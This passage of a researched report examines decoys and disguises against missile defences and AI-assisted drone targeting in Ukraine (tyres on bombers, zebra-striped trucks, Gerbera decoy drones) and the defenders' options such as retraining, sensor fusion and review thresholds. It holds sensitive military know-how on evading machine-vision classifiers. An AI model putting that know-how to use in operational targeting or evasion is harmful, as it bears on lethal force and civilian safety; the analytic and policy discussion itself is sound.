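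The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it would be for a country such as North Korea to progress from simple countermeasures to complex ones, and less about the test results. The Pentagon's testing office says the system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures", and the physicists accept that it may have some capability against such an attack. They add that, as of 2021, no flight test had included complex countermeasures.

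In a 2010 report, whose summary the Federation of American Scientists later published, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, gave some support to each side. The panel thought that, with reasonable time, money and expertise, an attacker could in principle field countermeasures that the defence couldn't handle at a reasonable cost. But it wrote that much remained to be learned about whether such countermeasures were practical.

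### Neither side has the other's data

Defenders of the programme argued from the start that it could tell lookalike decoys from warheads. According to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000), the Pentagon's case was that a decoy can copy some features of a warhead, such as its heat, size or radar echo, but can't copy all of them without being as large and heavy as a warhead. A defence that measures enough features should therefore find the difference, much as a two-colour seeker identifies a flare.

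This argument assumes that the defence knows the warhead's true features. A flare maker has to imitate an existing engine, but a warhead builder controls how both the real warhead and the decoys look. Better sensors might then show that ten objects all differ without showing which one carries the bomb.

The kill vehicle compares its sensor readings with stored information about the warhead's expected appearance. Engineers can measure that appearance beforehand for an American test target, but they have to infer it from intelligence for a North Korean warhead. The American Physical Society thinks the defence is unlikely to have detailed information about any decoys either. In Iraq and Kosovo, by contrast, analysts knew well what a Scud launcher or a T-55 looked like. Zhang and Wischik's preferred novelty score, the ratio of an object's probability under two distributions, would be hard to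 calculate here because the defence lacks good samples from both.

Simulations can't supply the missing data because they rely on the same guesses. The physicists report that the Missile Defense Agency developed its threat models in-house and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. JASON had recommended working more closely with the intelligence agencies, and the physicists say efforts to improve the flow of information are under way.

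Attackers also have to guess what the defender's sensors will detect. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that critics underestimate how hard it is to build decoys that work against sensors their designers have never examined. The US Navy spent nearly three years on the first decoys for its Polaris missile, then found that the Soviet defence's low-frequency radars could not see them, which made them useless as protection. In a Soviet trial in 1961, radar operators could tell inflatable decoys from the warhead, according to the designer of the defensive system, though the institute that built the decoys recorded that a state commission had praised its work.

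By 1978 the United States had spent $1.9 billion on its main programme for penetrating missile defences, or $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars. CSIS notes that the defender can change its discrimination software without the attacker knowing, which could suddenly make a decoy obsolete. Flight tests would reduce the attacker's uncertainty, but the United States, as the defender, might observe them and collect the data it lacks. The American Physical Society accepts that lookalike decoys might need flight tests, but thinks a country could test some warhead disguises on the ground, out of sight.

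CSIS's history is good evidence against the claim that effective decoys are easy to build, but weaker evidence that the defence would work. American planners wanted great confidence that their missiles would get through, so they often preferred extra warheads to decoys. A smaller nuclear power might settle for a fair chance that one warhead arrives, since one could destroy a city. CSIS also notes that American-built defences have shot down over Ukraine Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures, but those missiles were shorter-range, and the physicists regard intercontinental ones as a very different problem.

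The argument has continued over Golden Dome, the much larger missile shield that the Trump administration proposed in 2025. According to Defense One (2026), the decoy problem remains unsolved after decades of work. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, argue that no US system has yet been shown to be capable of intercepting even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They led the American Physical Society study, so their article restates its case instead of confirming it independently. Many details of Golden Dome remain secret, so their judgement of the new system is harder to check than their judgement of the old one.

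A defence can avoid the discrimination problem by intercepting the missile earlier or later in its flight. Once the objects re-enter the atmosphere, drag separates light decoys from heavy warheads, but less than a minute then remains before impact, so interceptors must be based close to what they protect. A defence can also attack the missile while its engines are burning, before it releases decoys, but it then has only a few minutes to reach the missile. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one solid-fuelled North Korean missile this way from orbit would take at least 1,600 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000.

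## Paint, tyres and decoy drones in the war in Ukraine

Earlier decoys had to deceive a radar operator, an aircrew or a heat-seeking missile. In Ukraine, some attack drones carry software trained on labelled images to recognise vehicles. Russian forces have changed the appearance of bombers and trucks, apparently to exploit gaps in those training images. There are many public photographs of the results but no public measurements of their effect.

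### Who picks the target

Paint can deceive software only when the software is identifying targets itself, and for much of the war it did little of that. Neither side was using AI-guided drones at scale in June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Both sides did have machine vision, in which a pilot picks an object on the video screen and the drone steers towards it even if the radio link fails. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera.

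A tracker of this kind doesn't need to identify the object as a truck, so unfamiliar paint should make little difference to it. It can still fail for other reasons. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. A drone that narrowly misses a painted truck may likewise have missed for reasons unrelated to the paint.

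Newer software relies more on recognising the target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells vision modules for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that its product can recognise a target passing through shadow or trees, where older trackers lost the patch of pixels they were following. He said one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent, though these are a seller's preliminary figures. If they are right, the improvement may bring a new weakness, because software that tracks a target by recognising it depends on its training data in a way that a pixel tracker does not.

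Reports also differ on how far away the software can recognise a target. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives an average range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions. Both may be right, since drones carry very different cameras.

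The painted trucks seem to be a response to the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that costs about $6,000. Ukrainian units use it against supply vehicles far behind the front. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the drone's software can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. The officer said the unit's policy is for the operator alone to decide, but also that a person "usually" takes the final decision. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Both speak for the side using the weapon and have reason to reassure foreign readers.

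Ukraine's Defence Ministry says operators fly long-range drones to a designated area, where onboard software takes over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that the Hornet drone can select a truck without any connection to its pilot, but that the exact role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, declined to discuss it. Remote human operators still flew battlefield drones in July 2026, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026).

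These accounts are consistent if the software searches for and suggests targets, the operator normally confirms them, and the drone can finish the attack alone when the link fails. Nobody outside the programme can say how often drones finish attacks alone.

A few drones may operate without human control. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need, but enough computing power to run recognition software. The Institute for the Study of War described what seems to be the same drone in 2025, when Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six.

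On the Ukrainian side, a senior defence-industry figure told New Scientist about a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats the report as unconfirmed.

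The V2U would be a better test of whether a disguise can deceive a recogniser, because no operator could correct its mistakes. But most of the public debate is about Russian disguises and Ukrainian weapons.

### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid over the wings and upper fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's heat signature and so confuse cruise missiles that use image matching, but said that nobody knew how well this worked.

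A missile with an image-matching seeker compares its sensor's images with pictures loaded before launch. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which use imaging heat sensors in the last stage of flight. At about the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine also began using a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar seeker. The timing supports the explanation that the tyres were meant to disrupt image matching. Other observers thought they were meant to give some physical protection against drones, and they could have been meant for both purposes.

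In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of AI that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation of its earlier explanation.

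Moore's remarks confirm less than that. They describe how recognition models behave, and the published quotations include no test result, failed attack or evidence of what Russian commanders intended. But Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", which suggests the US military may have better evidence it can't publish.

Moore also seems to have had in mind a model that learned from examples, rather than a seeker that matches stored pictures. Tyres could upset both, but the seeker needs a new picture in its library, whereas the model needs retraining. Moore's complaint was about the time retraining takes. If developers need six months to teach a model about tyres, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day, and the developers will have spent "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain".

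Russian forces also painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the ground at Engels air base, beside real bombers covered in tyres, and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. According to The War Zone, the outlines were probably meant to draw imaging seekers away from real targets. If so, Russian forces at Engels were using both evasion (the tyres) and spoofing (the outlines). The article does not report any missile hitting an outline or missing a covered bomber.

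### Striped trucks

The first reports of striped trucks came at the end of May 2026. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express described a black-and-white KamAZ military truck on 30 May, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described several images of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two designs, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both recall the dazzle paint on ships in the First World War. It isn't clear from the images how many trucks Russia has painted.

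The link between the paint and the Hornet comes from unofficial Russian sources. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) stated that the paint was meant to counter the drone's optics, but attributed this only to "available information". A Russian military blogger made the same link, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), another republished France 24 report. The timing makes the link plausible, since Azov began using longer-range versions of these drones in combat in January or February 2026, and President Zelensky said that Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April.

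Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint could work because it pushes the trucks out of distribution, but he expected any one design to be effective only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing them to retrain it again.

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect a detector's performance. He thought that dark green paint and the "Z" symbol on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a model to learn, but this is an informed guess, since outsiders haven't seen the dataset.

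Russian forces probably also had to guess what the targeting model had not been trained on. They have taken apart a captured Hornet, and a Russian volunteer group wrote a 100-page report on its components, but they did not have the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Nobody could therefore test a paint scheme on the real model. Zebra stripes were still an easy guess, since few photographs of Russian trucks taken before May 2026 can have shown them.

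A correct guess about the training data doesn't guarantee that the truck escapes, because much depends on how broad the system's labels are. Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank, a vehicle and a human apart "but not more than that". A system with a label as broad as "vehicle" might well apply it to a striped truck, much as RAND's models located a Jeep that they had no class for. De Cubber pointed out that armed forces have reason to keep labels narrow, so that a system trained on military buses doesn't target school buses. A painted truck would probably fall outside a narrower label more easily.

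The swirling design may have appeared because different units painted their trucks differently. RFE/RL suggested that it might mean the cycle of repainting had already begun. That seems unlikely, because Newdick had described both designs by 1 June, only days after the first photographs appeared, and Ukrainian developers could hardly have collected thousands of images and retrained a model in that time.

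A person can see a zebra-striped truck far more easily than a green one. Newdick therefore argues that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, even through a camera, and that it is presumably meant to defeat the search phase, not the final attack. This could still matter, because the Hornet's design may allow one operator to oversee several drones at once. That operator would depend on the software to flag trucks worth looking at, and might never see a striped truck that it didn't flag.

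Heat cameras are another problem for the paint. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said the paint would offer very little protection if a drone detects vehicles mainly by heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London was more cautious, because the result also depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint changes the truck's heat signature. The Hornet carries two cameras, but its manufacturer doesn't disclose even general specifications, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious a problem heat detection is for the paint.

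Newdick points out that developers could also train a drone to find the trucks by their pattern, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University expected that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough painted trucks, though Marijan warned that heavy training on one pattern could lead a system to flag civilian vehicles with similar markings. If Ukraine does retrain, a striped truck would be at greater risk than a plain one until somebody repainted it.

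One of the bloggers on the Russian side who reported the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and added that only combat experience would show whether it worked.

Later reporting hasn't settled whether the paint works. In June the Azov officer told The War Zone that no Russian tactic was yet protecting supply lines effectively, but the officer discussed nets and soldiers with shotguns and didn't mention paint. The Brave1 spokesman said that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but wouldn't give details. In July the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory quoted Humphreys as saying only that an AI "may not realize" what a striped truck is. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reported on 23 July that autonomous drones were pummelling Russian supply lines. The paint clearly hadn't stopped the campaign, but only some of the trucks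 were painted, so it could hardly have done so even if it worked perfectly on each of those.

Combat videos also can't show whether paint makes the software less likely to flag a truck. Ukrainian units mostly publish hits, and if a truck escapes because the software didn't flag it, there is no attack to film. A fair test would count the painted and plain trucks that drones flew past and compare the shares that the software flagged. If it flagged 80 per cent of plain trucks and 60 per cent of painted ones, researchers would need roughly 80 trucks of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine's recordings might contain enough cases, but Ukraine has little reason to publish a result that Russia could use.

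### Decoy drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range drones that carry explosives and fly into their targets. Alongside them it launches cheaper decoys, chiefly the Gerbera and the Parodiya, whose radar echoes are similar enough to a Shahed's that defenders treat them as armed. An anonymous source familiar with Russian drone production told the Associated Press that Russia devised the plan in late 2022 and named it Operation False Target, according to Ukrinform's *Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*.

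A Gerbera works because the defenders have seen its radar echo, or one very like it, many times before, so a novelty detector probably wouldn't flag it. Adding more Shaheds to the training data wouldn't solve this. The defender needs confirmed examples of Gerberas that differ from Shaheds in some way the radar can measure, or another sensor that detects something the decoy doesn't copy. The decoys are therefore good evidence that imitation can work against radar, but almost no evidence about whether an opponent can exploit a gap in training.

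Estimates of how many decoys Russia sends have varied over time:

- In 2024 the Associated Press's source and the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhiy Beskrestnov both put decoys at more than half of the drones aimed at Ukraine.
- Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, described an even split in February 2025, as reported by Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*. In Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, Ihnat gave the decoys' share as 40 per cent.
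- Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. The other 2,066, or 40 per cent, were decoys.
- For 2026, Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35 to 40 per cent in large attacks, and Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Intensity of Drone Launches Over Ukraine* (2026) cites an independent analyst's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent.

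The decline from about half may be real or may reflect different ways of counting. None of these shares measures how often a decoy drew fire that would otherwise have gone to an armed drone.

Decoys are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Frontliner puts a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attack with 60 Shaheds costs $3.6 million. Adding 40 Gerberas raises the cost by $100,000, or 3 per cent, and gives the defenders 67 per cent more drones to deal with. If the defenders fired one $500,000 missile at each decoy, they would spend $20 million.

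Ukraine has reduced that advantage with cheap interceptors. One of them, the Sting, costs about $2,500, so using one against each of the 40 decoys would cost about as much as the decoys. A Ukrainian air force commander said in February that interceptor drones accounted for about 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). If that official claim is accurate, other defences destroyed most of the drones. Interceptors can also miss, and each decoy still takes up a crew's time.

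The comparison of prices also leaves out the damage that an armed drone can do. If 40 per cent of incoming drones are decoys, a crew that ignores a drone it can't identify has a 60 per cent chance of ignoring an armed one. Shooting may therefore be the right choice even when the target turns out to be a foam decoy. Ihnat has said that some decoys also carry explosives, and Militarnyi reports that some carry reconnaissance equipment and help locate Ukrainian radars, so even a defender who could recognise every Gerbera might not be able to ignore them.

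Official claims that software can detect decoys need the same caution. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its long-range attack drones can tell real equipment on the ground from fakes by shape, surface texture and heat. In Euromaidan Press' account, the ministry gives no error rate and names no test. CSIS also reports that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but warns that the models need a constant supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate.

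Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, argues for deceiving such software in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). His own example involved deceiving people. In January 2025 his unit didn't know who held a trench, so he pretended over the radio to be in it and asked for help. Two minutes later a drone's heat camera showed two Russian soldiers and a third, unarmed person leaving a bunker to check the trench.

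Maurin proposes that armies should now aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as at enemy commanders. He expects a decoy either to create a false picture or, at worst, to use up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity before the system rejects it. He calls both outcomes hypotheses and writes, "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result". He discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. That interest is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but it makes his admission about the evidence more credible, because a decoy maker would gain from being able to cite a success.

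## What defenders recover, and what it costs them

Developers can retrain a recogniser once they know what is deceiving it. In RAND's test, this restored nearly all the performance lost to one trick. Other defences are meant to work against tricks nobody has identified yet, and they tend to reduce accuracy or take up reviewers' time.

### Retraining on a known trick

The clearest measurement of recovery comes from RAND's radar simulation. Reflectors cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 56. Zhang and colleagues had trained the detector to find MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes and classify each as one of ten types.

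Retraining added the reflections to the detector's training data, so they were no longer a gap. The test showed that the detector could learn to recognise vehicles despite one kind of reflection. The researchers didn't test it on a different disguise or a new type of vehicle, and nothing in its new training would have prepared it for either.

Zhang and colleagues also give no score for the retrained detector on images without reflections, so retraining may have made it less accurate on them. Outlier exposure had a similar side effect in tests by Li, Lu and colleagues. The RAND team didn't test reflections strong enough to hide a vehicle completely. Retraining couldn't help in that case, because the image would no longer contain the vehicle's own echo. The defender would need to measure something else, as German engineers did when they modified their radars to detect motion through chaff.

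*Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a US Army Cyber Institute briefing, gives figures for a system that analyses public text. Attackers altered spellings and swapped words to confuse it. Training the system on altered text reduced the attacks by 83 per cent, and checking the input for errors such as misspellings reduced them by 74 per cent. The slides don't define exactly what these percentages measure, and text is very different from thermal video. Still, checking the input took less effort than retraining and did almost as well, and it too worked because the defenders knew what kind of alteration to look for.

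### Speed and data

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and sending it out as a software update takes hours. Training people to work differently takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the problem, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often someone checks the system's output.

Evasion is particularly hard to notice because a truck that the software misses produces no report, whereas a decoy produces a false one that somebody may eventually investigate. Some manipulation does leave traces. In RAND's test of speaker recognition, the crude alterations stood clearly apart from ordinary recordings in a statistical plot, while the computed attack was harder to distinguish. A defender would need a large set of ordinary recordings to make that comparison.

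Delay matters because the opponent can change the disguise again. If developers take two weeks to notice a new paint scheme and two more to retrain the software, an opponent who repaints every six weeks keeps the software out of date for four weeks in every six. Halving the retraining time would reduce that only to three.

Zhang and colleagues say updating a model against a specific attack is "often trivial", but Todd Humphreys expected retraining for dazzle paint to take thousands of images. They probably had different kinds of data in mind. RAND's researchers could compute reflections and add them to as many radar images as they liked. Ukrainian developers have to film painted trucks or simulate them, and simulated images can be a poor substitute for real ones, as Rainey and colleagues found with radar.

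The war in Ukraine is producing a huge number of real images. Hale reported in June 2026 that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone video, about 57 years of continuous footage, to train AI for drones (*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

The number of hours recorded is a poor measure of how many gaps in the training data the footage will fill. A drone that follows one truck for a minute at 30 frames per second records 1,800 images of the same truck, on the same road and in the same light. A model needs variety more than repetition, and people still have to label what the images show. A model also can't learn what striped trucks look like from video recorded before the first ones appeared.

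Drone pilots found vehicles by eye, so their footage should include some that a recogniser would have missed, which is an advantage over footage selected by software. But vehicles that also deceived the pilots will be rare in the footage or unlabelled. Training on it should therefore make recognisers much better at handling mud, damage, smoke and awkward angles, which are common in the war, but improve them less reliably against new deliberate disguises.

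### Several sensors

A defender can also compare what different sensors detect, which engineers call sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals, because an attack on one kind of sensor would probably not affect the others. They did not measure how much performance fusion restores.

The TNO perturbation test gives some indirect support, because a pattern prepared on visible-light video did little harm to a separate thermal detector. But the researchers tested the detectors only one at a time.

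RAND's main evidence on fusion is the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Voting works well when sensors make few mistakes and make them independently. If each of three sensors fails to recognise a truck 10 per cent of the time, a majority fails less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the truck is so unfamiliar that each sensor fails 60 per cent of the time, a majority fails 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single sensor. Even at the 10 per cent failure rate, voting helps less if the sensors tend to fail together.

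A more cautious rule sends every disagreement to a person. With the familiar truck, the three sensors disagree 27 per cent of the time and all miss it once in a thousand times. With the unfamiliar truck, they disagree 72 per cent of the time and all miss it 22 per cent. The rule therefore catches most of the failures that a vote would miss, as long as someone has time to review more than a quarter of the familiar trucks.

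The Uber car's software had no such rule. The car's camera didn't detect the pedestrian until two seconds before impact, and Zhang and colleagues infer from the investigators' timeline that the software relied on individual sensors as their detections arrived, rather than really fusing the data. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions even when its label changed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

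That repair only required the car to track something moving into its path, not to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Better tracking would help a targeting system less, because a car can brake for an object it can't identify, but a weapon has to establish what the object is before it attacks. The system could still track an unidentified vehicle until another sensor or a person had examined it.

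Fusion also depends on having the sensors in the right place. RAND's scenario assumed surveillance by several kinds of sensor, but a radar would add weight and cost to a cheap attack drone such as the Hornet.

### Reserve models and scrambled images

RAND tested two ways of making a model harder to attack, using the same small photographs as in its test of attacker knowledge. In that test, complete secrecy raised the network's accuracy under attack from 8 to 18 per cent.

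A defender who fears theft could keep reserve models and switch to one if the first leaks. Zhang and colleagues split their training data into three parts and trained a separate model on each. Against an attacker without inside knowledge, these models were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate, compared with 18 per cent for the single model trained on all the data. The defender would therefore lose 6 to 8 percentage points from the start in order to have 10 to 12 per cent accuracy after a theft instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues concluded that splitting the data generally does more harm than good and may be worthwhile only when theft is likely.

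Their other defence scrambled the pixels of every image in a way an attacker would find hard to copy. They report that attacks became much less effective, but give no figure for the improvement. The model's accuracy fell by a reported 20 per cent, which would be from 73 per cent to 53 if they meant percentage points, or to about 58 if they meant a fifth of its previous accuracy. Either would be a large loss for a system that has to recognise vehicles every day and may rarely face a computed attack.

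Neither method does much about a gap in the training data. Three models trained on parts of one dataset share whatever gaps the full dataset has, and scrambling the pixels in an image of a striped truck doesn't make up for a lack of striped trucks in training. For real variety, a defender would have to collect different data and train models on it.

### Refusing more inputs

A system can instead reject inputs that look unusual rather than label them. Bastian lists one such defence against evasion, a "null" class for inputs altered beyond the expected variation. How much the defender loses depends on how many inputs the system rejects and what happens to them afterwards.

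Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass a surveillance drone in a day. Of these, 900 are civilian, 80 are ordinary military trucks and 20 are military trucks in unfamiliar paint. On a lenient setting, the system refuses to label 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles and ordinary trucks and 40 per cent of the painted trucks. On a strict setting, those rates rise to 20 per cent and 80 per cent. To keep the example simple, assume that the system labels the rest of the ordinary trucks correctly and the rest of the painted trucks as harmless, and that reviewers identify every refused vehicle correctly.

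| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles referred for review | 57 | 212 |
| Military trucks among them | 12 | 32 |
| Trucks missed if reviewers check every referral | 12 | 4 |
| Trucks missed if reviewers can check only 100 | 12 | 21 |
| Trucks missed if the system discards its refusals | 24 | 36 |

With enough reviewers, the strict setting cuts the number of missed trucks from 12 to 4, but at two minutes per vehicle it raises the daily workload from about two hours to seven. If the reviewers can check only 100 vehicles a day, chosen at random, about 17 trucks remain in the queue. Adding the four that received a harmless label brings the total to 21 missed trucks, nearly twice as many as on the lenient setting. The strict setting is better only if the reviewers can check about 160 vehicles a day.

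Reviewers could do better than picking images at random by starting with those most likely to show a truck, but that ranking would come from the software that had just failed to recognise those images. Reviewers may also look less closely on the strict setting, where 180 of the 212 referrals are civilian vehicles.

Real systems may reject far more than this, as Rainey and colleagues' detector did with known vehicles seen from an unfamiliar angle. In RAND's scenario, Zhang and colleagues assumed that people could analyse only a small part of the incoming data, which was the reason for using AI. They warned that enough decoys could force the defender to ignore the system altogether.

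### Military buses and school buses

Developers could also teach a system to accept a wider range of appearances, so that it recognises a truck whatever its paint. Geert De Cubber's warning to RFE/RL about military and school buses is a reason to be wary of this.

De Cubber described a recognition model that learns to associate labels with colours, patterns, textures and gradients in its training images. If developers show it military buses in every possible colour, it learns that colour doesn't matter. That makes it harder to deceive with paint, but it also removes one of the clearest ways to tell a green army bus from a yellow school bus. Shape may not replace that cue, because the two buses can have much the same body.

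This problem is worse wherever civilian vehicles outnumber military ones. In the example above, greater tolerance might let the system recognise ten more of the 20 painted trucks. If it also made the system mistake an extra 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for military ones, it would add nine civilian vehicles to the list of targets. An error rate that looks negligible in a laboratory would almost cancel the gain and put the people in those nine vehicles at risk of attack.

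RFE/RL reported that drones in Ukraine were destroying trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. Developers can reduce the risk to civilian vehicles by training the system on many vehicles labeled as civilian, though this mainly protects the kinds they include. A home-painted van or an unusual farm vehicle may still be as unlike the training data as a striped army truck.

A person who confirms each target can catch some of these errors. That protection is weakest when the radio link has failed and the drone finishes the attack alone. A system that recognises a narrow range of targets misses more disguised trucks, but it is probably also less likely to attack a bus when the link is down.

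### Official tests and rules

The US government has funded research on deception for years, including DARPA's programme *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD). DARPA wrote that existing defences tended to be "highly specific" and worked only against particular attacks. GARD was meant to find defences that work against broad categories of attack, and to judge them in realistic scenarios instead of by simple scores. Researchers from IBM, MITRE, Google and elsewhere produced a virtual test platform, a software toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials, all public.

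In March 2024 DARPA passed technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The tools make testing easier, but they are not evidence that any weapon passes the tests. They also cover some threats better than others. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library of such tools, had 39 attack modules according to Bastian's briefing. A model could withstand all 39 and still fail to recognise a vehicle that nobody had photographed.

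Bastian later managed SABER, DARPA's programme for attacking military AI in field exercises. It covers systems that classify or detect things, which DARPA calls discriminative AI, and excludes language models. Its red team may also attack the computer that runs the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an opponent could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. Changing the surroundings is closer to the Marines' cardboard box than to a computed pattern, so SABER may provide better evidence on training gaps than GARD's tools.

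SABER will test ground vehicles first and then repeat the exercises with drones. The defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the programme (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, February 2026). If the two-year schedule began that month, the ground-vehicle exercises would end around March 2027 and the drone exercises around the end of 2027. DARPA's programme page describes SABER's aims but gives no results.

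US policy already requires weapons developers to plan for deception. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for tests that give confidence a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the system's algorithms on new data. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that this reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) still lists the requirement to test against countermeasures.

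The directive requires developers to test any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, including retraining, to make sure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. If the intended targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved, the weapon also needs a new senior review. A new paint scheme on a familiar truck might not require that review, but adding a new class of vehicle might well. These checks should catch some updates that would endanger civilians, but they also give the opponent more time to use the disguise. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

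The directive sets no numerical limit on how long reprogramming may take or how often a weapon may misidentify a target. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. But the directive also says that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which leaves developers and commanders to choose between a strict and a lenient setting.

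The directive also does not guarantee that a person will review each target. A defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive. But the 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

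These rules may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by early September, and to review it every year. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology. He expected the armed forces to keep putting reliability first. Some Democrats in Congress feared that the revision would weaken safety testing.

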